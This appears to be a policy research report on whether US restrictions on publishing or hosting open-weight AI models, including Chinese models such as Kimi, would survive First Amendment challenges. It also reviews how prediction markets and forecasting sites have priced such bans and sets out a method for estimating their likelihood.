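
The argument for protection starts with a court case about encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a State Department licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The department refused to license either the program's source code or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The trial judge compared source code,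 the text that programmers write and read, to mathematical or musical notation. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The panel did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.

The panel's opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case with more judges. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department then settled. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, regulators loosened the rules before the rehearing and the case ended years later on a technicality. SAN's account fits the court record better, since a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

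*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code as an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But it told the trial court to consider what the code could do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, issued under section 1201, the copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. A developer could therefore persuade a court that weights are speech and still lose a challenge to restrictions on releasing them.

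Rozenshtein thinks weights are much closer to object code than to source code. A skilled engineer can't tell what billions of numbers mean by reading them, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: the best way to explain a padlock may be to hand one over, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protection. Another argument against it is that nobody wrote the numbers, since the training process set them. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) makes the related argument that the text models produce isn't speech, because a model intends nothing by it.

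One argument for protecting model weights is that human choices shaped them. Barthold (2026) says in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. Another writer in Lawfare argues that language models deserve the strongest protection because, unlike a model of protein folding, they model expression itself. Defenders can also compare weights to scientific data, such as a seismograph's raw output, which may deserve protection even though few people can read it. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something.

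Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive for most commercial releases. It is weaker when someone publishes weights to make a point or to let other researchers study them. One example is Perplexity's R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 with Beijing's censorship removed, whose very name is a political statement. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply when distributing the weights expresses a message, although he thinks the government could still win.

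Courts have been reluctant to answer even the easier question of whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The first court to face it was "not prepared" to decide at an early stage of the case, and the parties then settled (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

### Three tests applied to one licence

Suppose Congress requires a Commerce Department licence before anyone publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If weights are not speech, the requirement would easily survive a free-speech challenge, because the government would need only a rational reason for it. If weights are speech, a court could apply any of three doctrines. One of them, prior restraint, can apply together with either of the other two.

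A prior restraint stops speech before it reaches anyone, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. The classic example is a requirement to get a licence before publishing. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get a prompt court decision. Judges have been more tolerant of permit rules that don't depend on content. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit rule for large events in parks because officials had to follow clear standards and courts could review their decisions. Commerce would argue that a threshold based on computing power is also content-neutral.

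Under strict scrutiny, a restriction based on what speech communicates survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The 10²⁶ threshold doesn't mention content, but officials might refuse a licence because a model can explain how to build a virus. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but the developer would argue that filtering its training data would restrict less speech, and that a ban achieves little while a comparable Chinese model is free to download. The government would say it was judging what the model can do, not the ideas it expresses. That argument is easier to make about a model that can break into a network by itself than about one that gives good answers about viruses.

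Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions that don't depend on content. Such restrictions survive if they advance an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and don't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The developer's best argument would be that training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the licence would delay many harmless models. But the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive measure or solve the whole problem at once. The licence would have a reasonable chance of surviving this test, which courts are most likely to apply if they follow *Junger* and *Corley*.

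Courts have little experience with dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no appeals court ruled. A developer whose model was only slightly better than Kimi would similarly argue that suppressing what others already publish is pointless.

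### What the TikTok ruling decided

TikTok and a group of American users challenged the 2024 law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, arguing that the provisions aimed at TikTok violated the First Amendment. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as it applied to the challengers.

The justices doubted that the law regulated speech directly, because it dealt with who controlled a company. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that it plainly did.

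The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to the content of the videos. The government had also argued that China could secretly change what users saw. The Court did not decide whether preventing this was a legitimate reason for the law, since it concluded that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this restraint, writing that what one person calls covert manipulation another calls "editorial discretion".

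Much of this reasoning would help the government defend a law aimed at Chinese control of AI models. The justices wrote that a law's focus on a foreign adversary might affect whether the First Amendment applies. They also noted that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Moonshot therefore could not object on its own behalf to losing American distribution, although American hosts and users could. The justices deferred to Congress's predictions about national security even though nobody had shown that China had used TikTok to get American data. These points would not help the government much against Amazon or Nvidia, which are American companies with their own speech rights and no foreign owner.

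Still, restrictions on downloaded weights would be harder to defend than the TikTok law. A copy of Kimi on an American server doesn't have to send anything to China, so the concern about data collection that justified the TikTok law mostly doesn't apply. Congress could instead cite the risk of hidden flaws, which is unrelated to the ideas a model expresses, but it would need good evidence. In the TikTok case, the Court required reasonable inferences from substantial evidence and did not consider the classified material the government submitted. The House committees' November report has a classified annex, so lawmakers who want to use the report in court may have to make more of it public.

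The TikTok ban was also conditional, and a sale would have lifted it. A sale would not change weights that people have already downloaded, so a ban on Kimi would probably be permanent. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and wrote that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

### The right to receive a foreign model

Americans have a right to speak and a right to receive information, including information from hostile countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold thinks the right to receive information also covers what AI models produce. Atkinson and colleagues disagree because they think there is no speech for the user to receive.

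It probably matters whether a rule stops people from running a model or only from downloading it. Someone who asks Kimi about Taiwan gets text to read and judge, much like the recipients of propaganda in *Lamont*, while someone who downloads the weights gets a file that nobody reads. Rozenshtein concedes that users may have a right to use a model, and compares the model to a video game, which the government could not ban even though its object code isn't speech. He adds that most people don't need the weights because they use closed models or reach models through the cloud.

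That answer works only if the rule against publishing weights leaves hosted services alone. If the government also orders American hosts to drop the model, downloading it may be the only way to use it without sending questions to China. A ban on both publishing and hosting would therefore be easier to challenge than a ban on either one.

Even then, users might lose. The justices in the TikTok case upheld the law while acknowledging that the Court had recognised an interest in receiving information. A company that uses Kimi to write software would also have a weaker claim than a student who uses it to learn how Chinese models describe Tiananmen Square.

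### Licensing with First Amendment protections

Vagle's proposal to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme does not depend on whether weights are speech. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) had already told NTIA that officials might have to tailor any policy on open models to constitutional limits.

The standard model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time. The censor must also go to court to stop a film, instead of leaving the film-maker to sue, and the court must rule quickly. A licence for weights could work the same way. Commerce might publish its criteria and have 30 days to judge a finished model, after which the developer could release it unless a judge agreed to extend the delay.

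Developers currently have far less protection in practice. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects that Fable 5 returned in July with safety filters whose thresholds the Commerce Department had reviewed in private, without a published standard or any means of appeal.

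People who regard weights as tools can object that all this is unnecessary. The Commerce Department doesn't seek a judge's approval before refusing an export licence for a machine tool, and treating weights differently would give developers a constitutional argument they might not otherwise have.

The deadline may be hard to meet. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testing a model for biological or hacking ability may take weeks. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, an understaffed office could let through a dangerous model that nobody could recall. The government could reduce this danger by starting the review period only when the developer has handed over the model and its test results. Secret evidence would be harder to deal with. Officials may not want to reveal which attacks a model can carry out, but a developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. Gorsuch warned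 in the TikTok case that using such evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

Opponents of licensing are right that a fast and fair procedure doesn't help a developer if the standard for refusal is itself unconstitutional. The procedural protections are still worth including because they would limit arbitrary delays even if courts later decided that weights are not speech.

### Lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

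No court appears to have ruled on model weights in 2026. The only known suit against Commerce's June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says the suit relied on the export-control act, the emergency-powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and mentions no free-speech claim. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to a notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. While its models were offline, it said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate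 rather than sue, which is one reason the central questions remain open.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Judge Rita Lin, who had voiced First Amendment concerns, ruled for the company. A narrower case was still pending at the time in the federal appeals court in Washington. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models, so it concerns punishment for a company's position, not the publication of weights.

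In March a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the law gives customers information they can use to choose between models. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that such laws may still be vulnerable. The judge's reasoning also applies better to public disclosure to customers than to a confidential report to the Commerce Department.

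Trump used his emergency powers to bar Americans from providing services to sanctioned people at the International Criminal Court. In July 2025, courts in Maine and New York stopped the government from enforcing the order against the Americans who had sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump* and *Rona v. Trump*. Both courts relied on the First Amendment, so declaring an emergency would not protect sanctions on Moonshot from a free-speech challenge.

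### Which measures are most exposed

The table ranks the main measures from most to least exposed to a First Amendment challenge. It does not cover whether an agency has the legal power to act.

| Measure | Main reason for its position |
|---|---|
| An order that stops one American developer from publishing | It is a prior restraint on an American company, with no published standard |
| A ban on American releases above a threshold | The threshold may be neutral, but no developer can win approval |
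| A ban on downloading Chinese models | It restricts what private individuals may receive, and the exception for informational materials may apply if it rests on emergency powers |
| A ban on uncensoring | It could forbid political projects like R1 1776, though *Corley* supports limits on distributing tools |
| A licence with clear criteria and quick court review | It is still a prior restraint, but the protections answer the main objections |
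| An order that hosts drop a named Chinese model | The TikTok ruling helps, if the reason is security and not propaganda |
| Liability for harm | It applies after publication, though courts hesitate to punish publishers for what readers do |
| Testing and reporting duties | They don't stop publication if officials can't act on the results |
| Warnings to companies | Officials may persuade but not coerce |
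| Procurement bans | The government can generally choose what it buys |

A measure's vulnerability to a First Amendment challenge can depend on its purpose. An order to hosts would be among the most vulnerable measures if officials justified it by citing Chinese models' answers about Taiwan. A procurement ban is usually safe, but not if officials use it to punish a company for its views, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon shows. For warnings, the closest precedent is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a New York financial regulator could not coerce insurers into dropping the gun-rights group because of its advocacy. A banking regulator who warned honestly about flaws in Kimi would face much less legal risk, unless she threatened banks that kept using it.

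The upper half of the table is mostly prediction, because no court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech, whether a capability test is a content-based rule, or whether Americans have a right to download a foreign model. The lower half has better support, but from cases about other products and disputes. Even the TikTok ruling, the closest guide to a ban on hosting, concerned an app that collected its users' data.

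## What forecasters have been asked and what they answered

Court rulings can suggest which restrictions would survive a challenge, but they are little help in predicting whether officials will impose any. Several forecasting sites have published estimates of that likelihood, though most of their questions are about AI law in general or closed models. The question closest to a ban on open weights attracted almost no money.

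### How to read a price

On a prediction market, people trade shares in an answer. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 17 cents is fair if the event has a 17% chance, so people read the price as a probability. A trader who thinks the chance is 5% can buy No shares, which pushes the Yes price down.

Traders correct a wrong price only if the profit is worth their time. Somebody may spend days reading export regulations when millions of dollars are at stake, but even a perfect forecast earns very little in a market with a few hundred dollars at stake, so a bad price can last for months. A price is also less reliable when the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell is wide, because the true consensus could lie anywhere inside it.

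Polymarket takes bets in cryptocurrency, and Kalshi is a regulated American exchange. Traders on Manifold use play money, so they compete mostly for reputation. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes a central estimate close to the median. Having more forecasters makes that estimate harder for one person to move, much as having more money does on a market. In a group of ten, one person who moves from 10% to 90% raises the average by 8 points. Even a large group may share a mistake, though, if its members have all read the same headline.

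### Polymarket's question on an open-source ban

Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026) reproduces the rules and price of the closest question, which Polymarket opened in mid-July. On 15 July a Yes share was priced at 17 cents, though a buyer would have paid about 19.5 cents and a seller would have received about 14.5. Traders had exchanged $261.55 in total, nearly all of it in the previous day. Outstanding orders came to roughly $1,700, so one person with a modest budget could have moved the price several cents.

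The price dates from the day before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so it reflects the views of a few traders before the summer's dispute over Chinese models. It is not a substitute for a December price, which has to come from Polymarket.

The market's rules count a law, an executive order, an export control or "any other formal action" by the government, which is broad enough to include a Commerce Department prohibition or Treasury sanctions. Recommendations, pending bills, hearings, investigations and other non-binding or preliminary steps don't count on their own.

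The action must also have "the intent to ban" distribution, access or use, so a ban would resolve the question Yes even if officials could not enforce it. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, warned that an outright ban might be nearly impossible to enforce. An order with some other aim might not resolve the question Yes, even if it made a model unavailable. For example, if Commerce told Amazon to keep Ergo's weights from foreigners, Amazon might delete them from Hugging Face because it could not screen downloads. Americans would lose the model too, but Commerce could say it had never meant to ban it for them.

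The rules define an open-source model as a general-purpose model whose weights and source are publicly downloadable and usable on the user's own hardware. A model with a restrictive licence can still qualify, as Kimi does despite Moonshot's conditions on large companies. Specialised, research-only, preview-only and deprecated models don't qualify. The question resolves yes if at least one qualifying model is restricted.

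To count, a ban must target the general public's ordinary access to a model "across ordinary public channels" in the United States. Removing a model from one channel is not enough. The rules don't define "channel", which causes most of the difficulty in the cases below.

For a ban to count, the government must act between the question's opening and the end of 31 December 2026, Eastern time. The ban can be temporary, and it can take effect later or never.

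### Five cases

With **a federal device ban**, the question would resolve No, because the ban covers public employees rather than the general public, and those employees can still use the model at home. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) mentions such bans on DeepSeek by the Navy and the Pentagon. The DHS order against DeepSeek would not count for the same reason, although it also covers contractors.

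**An order to one host** would probably resolve the question No. If Commerce told Hugging Face to delete Kimi, it would remove the model from only one channel. Traders holding Yes could argue that Hugging Face is the main public source and that officials wanted the model removed everywhere. An order to every American host would probably resolve the question Yes, even if foreign sites kept the files. It is unclear how the question would resolve if the order covered only the three largest hosts.

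**A licence for future releases** is the hardest case. A binding rule would be a formal action, but requiring approval is not obviously a ban, and the models covered would not yet be publicly downloadable. Yes holders would cite the sentence in the question's rules under which it is enough for one open-source model to be "restricted". If the licensing office approved most applications, the ordinary meaning of "ban" would favour No. The case for Yes would be much stronger if the licensing rule presumed refusal or also covered models already on the internet.

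**A supply-chain prohibition on Kimi** would very likely resolve the question Yes. It would name a qualifying model and stop American hosts from supplying it to anyone. Existing users might keep their copies, as Kaspersky's customers did, but banning distribution is enough because the rules list distribution, access and use as alternatives. Timing is the main obstacle. A provisional decision is only preliminary, and if Moonshot received one on 4 December, its 30 days to reply would end on 3 January, after the deadline.

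**A soft-law warning** would resolve No, because the rules exclude recommendations. That remains true even if every American bank drops Chinese models in response.

Adding a company to the Entity List would be an export control, which the rules mention by name, but the question would probably also resolve No in that case, since the listing would not stop Americans from downloading the company's models. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Headlines about a DeepSeek listing could easily have moved the price despite the probable No resolution.

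If traders dispute an outcome, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that these voters have a reason to be honest, since their currency loses value if people stop trusting the results. The system works most of the time, but some seemingly simple questions lead to long disputes, including one about whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit.

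Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a closer parallel. Traders had bet on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company quietly opened it to a small group of testers, and the traders disagreed about whether this made it "live". A ban that covered only some hosts would cause the same dispute. The price of a Yes share therefore reflects both the chance of a ban and a guess about how strangers will vote on whether it counts.

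By 4 December, no federal action that clearly met the rules was publicly known, and 27 days remained.

### Neighbouring questions

Several other questions sound similar but cover different events. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026) gives the rules of a Polymarket question about flagship models from thirteen companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon. Any formal action counts if it causes a general loss of public access in the United States, whatever its purpose. The rules give the example of a company that withdraws a model from everyone because the government has barred foreigners from using it, as happened to Anthropic in June.

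A ban on Kimi could resolve the intent question Yes and this one No, because this one requires public access to end across all ordinary channels before the deadline. That is hard to achieve once people have copied the weights to many sites. The reverse could happen if another letter like June's removed a closed model from the market without affecting an open one. Orrery also lists prices for two narrower versions, *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* and *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*.

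Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) counts any new binding restriction on accessing, exporting, serving or deploying any American company's model except Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An order that kept Ergo's successor off the internet would qualify. The rules exclude bans on foreign models such as Kimi, as well as controls on chips and computing power.

The other questions are mainly about legislation. Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* compares how newly enacted US law treats open and closed models. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* has by far the most forecasters. Under its wording, which Manifold's question of the same title reproduces, the statute or order must impose a new safety duty on private companies that depends on a model's general capability.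 A capability limit on publishing weights would count, but procurement rules would not, and a ban on Kimi because it is Chinese probably would not either.

Kalshi's question, shown in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, resolves yes only if there is an act of Congress. One provision that would qualify is a limit on US citizens' ability to use foreign language-model products. If the annual defence bill barred contractors from using Chinese models, there might be a dispute over whether this counted, because contractors' staff are citizens but the clause would restrict them only at work.

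| Question | Source | Answer | Date of answer | Forecasters or money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government removes another major model in 2026 | Orrery | 44% | 4 July 2026 | $5,500 |
| Government removes another Anthropic model in 2026 | Orrery | 31% | 4 July 2026 | $10,400 |
| Government removes a major Chinese model in 2026 | Orrery | 22% | 8 July 2026 | $24.63 |
| New export directive on another US model in 2026 | Manifold | 52% | 17 June 2026 | 23 traders |
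| Tighter law for open than closed AI before 2028 | Metaculus | 25% | October 2024 | 10 forecasters |
| Federal AI safety statute or order in 2026 | Metaculus | 21% | 26 July 2026 | 820 forecasters |
| AI regulation becomes law in 2026 | Solflare | 32% | March 2026 | Not stated |

The difference between the 22% for removing a Chinese model and the 17% for banning an open-source one means nothing, because people had traded less than $25 on the first question and the second had a 5-cent gap between bid and offer. One would expect removal to be less likely than a ban, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and ending all ordinary access to such a model is harder than issuing an order against it. The exception would be if traders expected officials to target a closed Chinese service.

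Events have since made most of the answers in the table out of date. On Metaculus's question about tighter law, the ten forecasters gave a median of 25% and a mean of 31.5%, so a few of them must have given much higher probabilities than the rest. The question still has a year left, but Congress appears to have passed no law since those forecasts that treats open models more strictly. In August 2026 the White House moved in the opposite direction by leaving open models out of its voluntary tests.

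Manifold's 52% estimate dates from five days after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, when a repeat seemed easy to imagine. Commerce soon reversed itself, which *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) called one of several flip-flops. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 would not count, because it followed a request rather than a binding order. By 4 December, no qualifying directive was publicly known, and the government had not removed another major model.

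In the comments on that question, an automated account wrote that it had raised the price from 50% to about 57% by spending 146 units of play money. It put the true chance near 70%, partly because the Commerce Department issues rules so often, although many of those rules concern chips and would not count. A bot on Manifold's copy of the safety-law question raised its estimate from 12% to 45% after consulting another AI model. It relied heavily on reports that the White House was studying compulsory vetting, but the order Trump signed on 2 June made vetting voluntary. The 23 traders may therefore represent far fewer than 23 independent judgments.

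Smaller crowds gave higher figures that summer. In June, seven traders on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* put the chance at 35%, although the question required a law or a final agency rule aimed at the most dangerous models. Five Manifold traders put the chance of a government mandate restricting an OpenAI or xAI model before 2027 at 40%. A month later, 820 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a safety law or order at 21%. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but where they overlap, the larger crowd deserves more weight.

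### Expert forecasts

No expert panel appears to have published a probability for US restrictions on open weights. The closest forecast is in *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* by State of AI, which also publishes an annual industry report. It predicted that a major laboratory would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the current administration. This forecast is about how companies would respond to Washington, and if it came true, it would suggest that officials favoured openness. Traders on Manifold gave it a 15% chance in February 2026. Meta and Amazon have since released open-weight models, but it is hard to prove that either did so to please the White House.

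### How the expired questions ended

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Polymarket opened two questions on whether the government would ban its models. Both required a ban on access or use by "the majority of Americans" to become legally enforceable before the deadline. This is stricter than the 2026 wording, which counts a ban that has not yet taken effect. The device bans of early 2025 did not affect most Americans, although The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* noted reports that the White House was considering broader measures. According to the tracker Struct, the last Yes shares in both markets sold for a tenth of a cent.

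Where a platform's official decision is unclear, the table gives the outcome that public events suggest.

| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Forecasters or money traded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek ban, first market | 31 March 2025 | 0.1% in the last trades | $547,000; 918 traders | No |
| DeepSeek ban, second market | 30 June 2025 | 0.1% in the last trades | $162,000; 534 traders | No |
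| Federal AI safety bill in 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 0.1% in the last trades | $110,000; 499 traders | No |
| Licences to train large models, US or California | 31 December 2025 | 10% in March 2025 | 43 forecasters | Almost certainly No |
| Limits on transferring trained models | 31 December 2025 | 3% to 89% in November 2025, by type of limit | Not stated | Unclear |
| Three prominent politicians call for an open-weight ban | 31 March 2026 | 37% in October 2025 | 52 traders | Probably No |
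| New controls on frontier AI development | 31 July 2026 | None found | Not stated | Probably No |

Struct also hosts the 2025 safety-bill question and its successor, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, under which a law forbidding the release of specific models would count. By June 2026, 597 traders had put $96,465 into the successor, several hundred times as much as had gone into the question about open-source models.

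Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) had the simplest outcome. Neither government appears to have required such a license, so a forecast of 10% was reasonable.

In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, forecasters gave 89% to denying transfers to some entities and 85% to denying them to as many as 99 countries, but only 10% to denying them to 100 or more. The 10% is puzzling because the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted closed weights in most of the world, was still in the regulations in November 2025. Forecasters may have assumed that an unenforced rule would not count. The outcome depends more on whether such a rule counts under the question's wording than on anything that happened in Washington that year.

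Manifold's *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight* required at least three people who had held high office or been on a major party's presidential ticket to call openly for a ban. Calls for regulation did not count. The question's author said in the comments that opposing any more releases at or above GPT-4's level of computing power should count, but that requiring closed models for military funding should not. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an April 2026 paper that nobody in Congress was calling for a ban on open-source AI. This suggests a No but doesn't settle the question, because governors and former officials could also have qualified.

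The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) required a broadly applicable rule on frontier model weights, computing power or cloud access to resolve as yes. Commerce's June letter, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, was the year's most dramatic AI export control, but it probably did not count because it was addressed to a single company.

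Commerce's November rule on remote computing power was broader. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere will provide large amounts of advanced computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers customers that train models on such a company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It might well have met RAND's criteria, but it came nearly four months after the deadline.

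That rule may affect the supply of open-weight models more than any of the bans in these questions would. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. A forecaster could therefore be right that the government would not ban Moonshot's Kimi, yet not foresee that Americans would get fewer new versions of it.

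### What so short a record shows

Nearly all these questions resolved No, or probably did, so someone who answered 0% every time would have looked like an excellent forecaster without knowing anything about AI policy.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of five unrelated questions and all five resolve No. The chance of that result is 59% (0.9⁵) if the true probability was 10% each time, and 33% (0.8⁵) if it was 20%. Five Noes are only weak evidence for 10% over 20%, because they are less than twice as likely at 10%. The real record is even weaker evidence because the questions are related. The two DeepSeek markets covered overlapping periods, so if one had resolved Yes, the other probably would have too.

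The final prices in the DeepSeek markets are also not evidence of foresight. By the time a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent, the deadline was close and traders could see that no ban was coming. Judging the markets' accuracy would require the prices from late January 2025, when the outcome was still open.

The only clear Yes on a software ban came from a question about TikTok. In early 2025, crypto.news (2025) reported odds of 79% on Polymarket and 89% on Kalshi that a ban would come by May. Polymarket's question eventually drew $119.7 million, according to the tracker Accrue, which lists its final price as 100%. But Congress had already passed a law that named the app and set a date, so traders had far more information than they have ever had about open-weight models. TikTok then shut down, but most Americans could use it again in less than a day, and many people would say the ban never really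 happened.

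## How to estimate the chance of a restriction

The expired forecasting questions are too few, and ended too much alike, to supply a probability by themselves. A forecaster can build one in five steps:

1. Fix the event and the deadline.
2. Choose comparable past cases and count how often they ended in a restriction.
3. Separate the legal routes by which the event could happen.
4. Adjust for current politics.
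5. Update on news.

Some of the inputs below are illustrative judgements, not measurements. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

### Two events that need separate forecasts

"The US restricts open-weight models" could mean that the government stops American hosts from offering one Chinese model, such as Kimi, or that it limits what American developers in general may publish. Officials might be able to do the first with supply-chain rules or sanctions against a foreign company. The second probably needs a new law, which the affected companies could lobby against and challenge on free-speech grounds.

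The same news can make a restriction on Chinese models more likely and a restriction on American models less likely. If an American company released an open model as good and as cheap as Kimi, businesses would lose less from a ban on Kimi, so officials might be more willing to impose one. The White House would also have more reason to protect American releases. A single combined forecast can't show both changes. Polymarket likewise ran separate questions on the removal of a major Chinese model and of another major model of any origin.

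The forecaster also has to decide whether a short-lived order counts. Commerce's order against Anthropic ran from 12 June to 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. That order would have fulfilled a forecast of "a restriction at any time in 2026" but not one of "a restriction in force at the end of 2026".

### Converting an estimate to another period

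The simplest way to convert a probability from one period to another is to assume that the event is equally likely to happen on every day. If the daily rate is *r*, the chance that the event happens within *d* days is:

*P = 1 − exp(−r × d)*

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. On 15 July 2026, Polymarket's question about a ban on an open-source model stood at 17%, Orrery shows, with 169 days left until 31 December. The rate follows from turning the formula round:

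*r = −ln(1 − 0.17) ÷ 169 ≈ 0.0011 a day*

For the last 27 days of the year, counted from 4 December, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.0011 × 27), or about 2.9%. For a full year it gives about 33%. So a trader who accepted 17% in July and had learned nothing since should have estimated about 3% in early December. Anyone still estimating 17% then must have believed that the daily risk was six times as high as in July. The best offers to buy and sell in July were 14.5% and 19.5%, which convert to 2.5% and 3.4%, so the gap between them adds little uncertainty.

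The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful here. Political risk comes in bursts, such as the argument that followed the release of Kimi K3. Legal procedure also affects when a restriction can happen. A supply-chain prohibition normally takes at least 30 days after a provisional decision, so without such a decision, a prohibition in December was very unlikely, whereas sanctions could still have come on any day.

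Months that pass without a ban are also evidence that one is less likely. Suppose that in July there was a 50% chance that officials were serious about a ban. If they were, they had a 34% chance of imposing one by the end of the year, and if not, they would never impose one. The overall chance of a ban by the end of the year was therefore 17%. After 142 days without a ban, the chance that officials are serious falls from 50% to 41%. Accounting for this matters more over longer periods. It lowers the estimate for the last 27 days of the year only from 2.9% to 2.7%, but it lowers the estimate for the next full year from 33% to about 25%.

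### Which past cases are comparable

The Commerce Department has used its supply-chain powers for at least two final prohibitions since it got them in May 2019: the ban on Kaspersky's software and the rule on internet-connected cars. These are the closest cases in legal form to a restriction on open-weight models, although both concerned products that a foreign company could keep controlling after the sale.

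The TikTok law is closer in public importance. Trump first tried to ban the app in August 2020, and Congress passed the law in April 2024. Nothing binding happened for most of that time, but the bill that passed went from introduction to signature in about seven weeks because leaders attached it to a foreign-aid package. Action against Huawei, which the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite as a warning, took longer. Congress passed a law to remove its equipment in 2020, eight years after the first House warning. Campaigns against a cheap and popular Chinese product therefore tend to be slow.

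No federal bill that would directly limit AI models has passed since Senator Hawley introduced his in January 2025. This is only weak evidence about future bills, because even if Congress had a 30% chance of passing such a law each year, it would pass none in a period this short about half the time. Prospects can also change quickly after a bill fails. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, recalls that Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act, a chip bill, removed from the annual defence bill in 2025. By 4 December 2026, the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committee chairman had agreed to put its successor, the AI Overwatch Act, into this year's bill.

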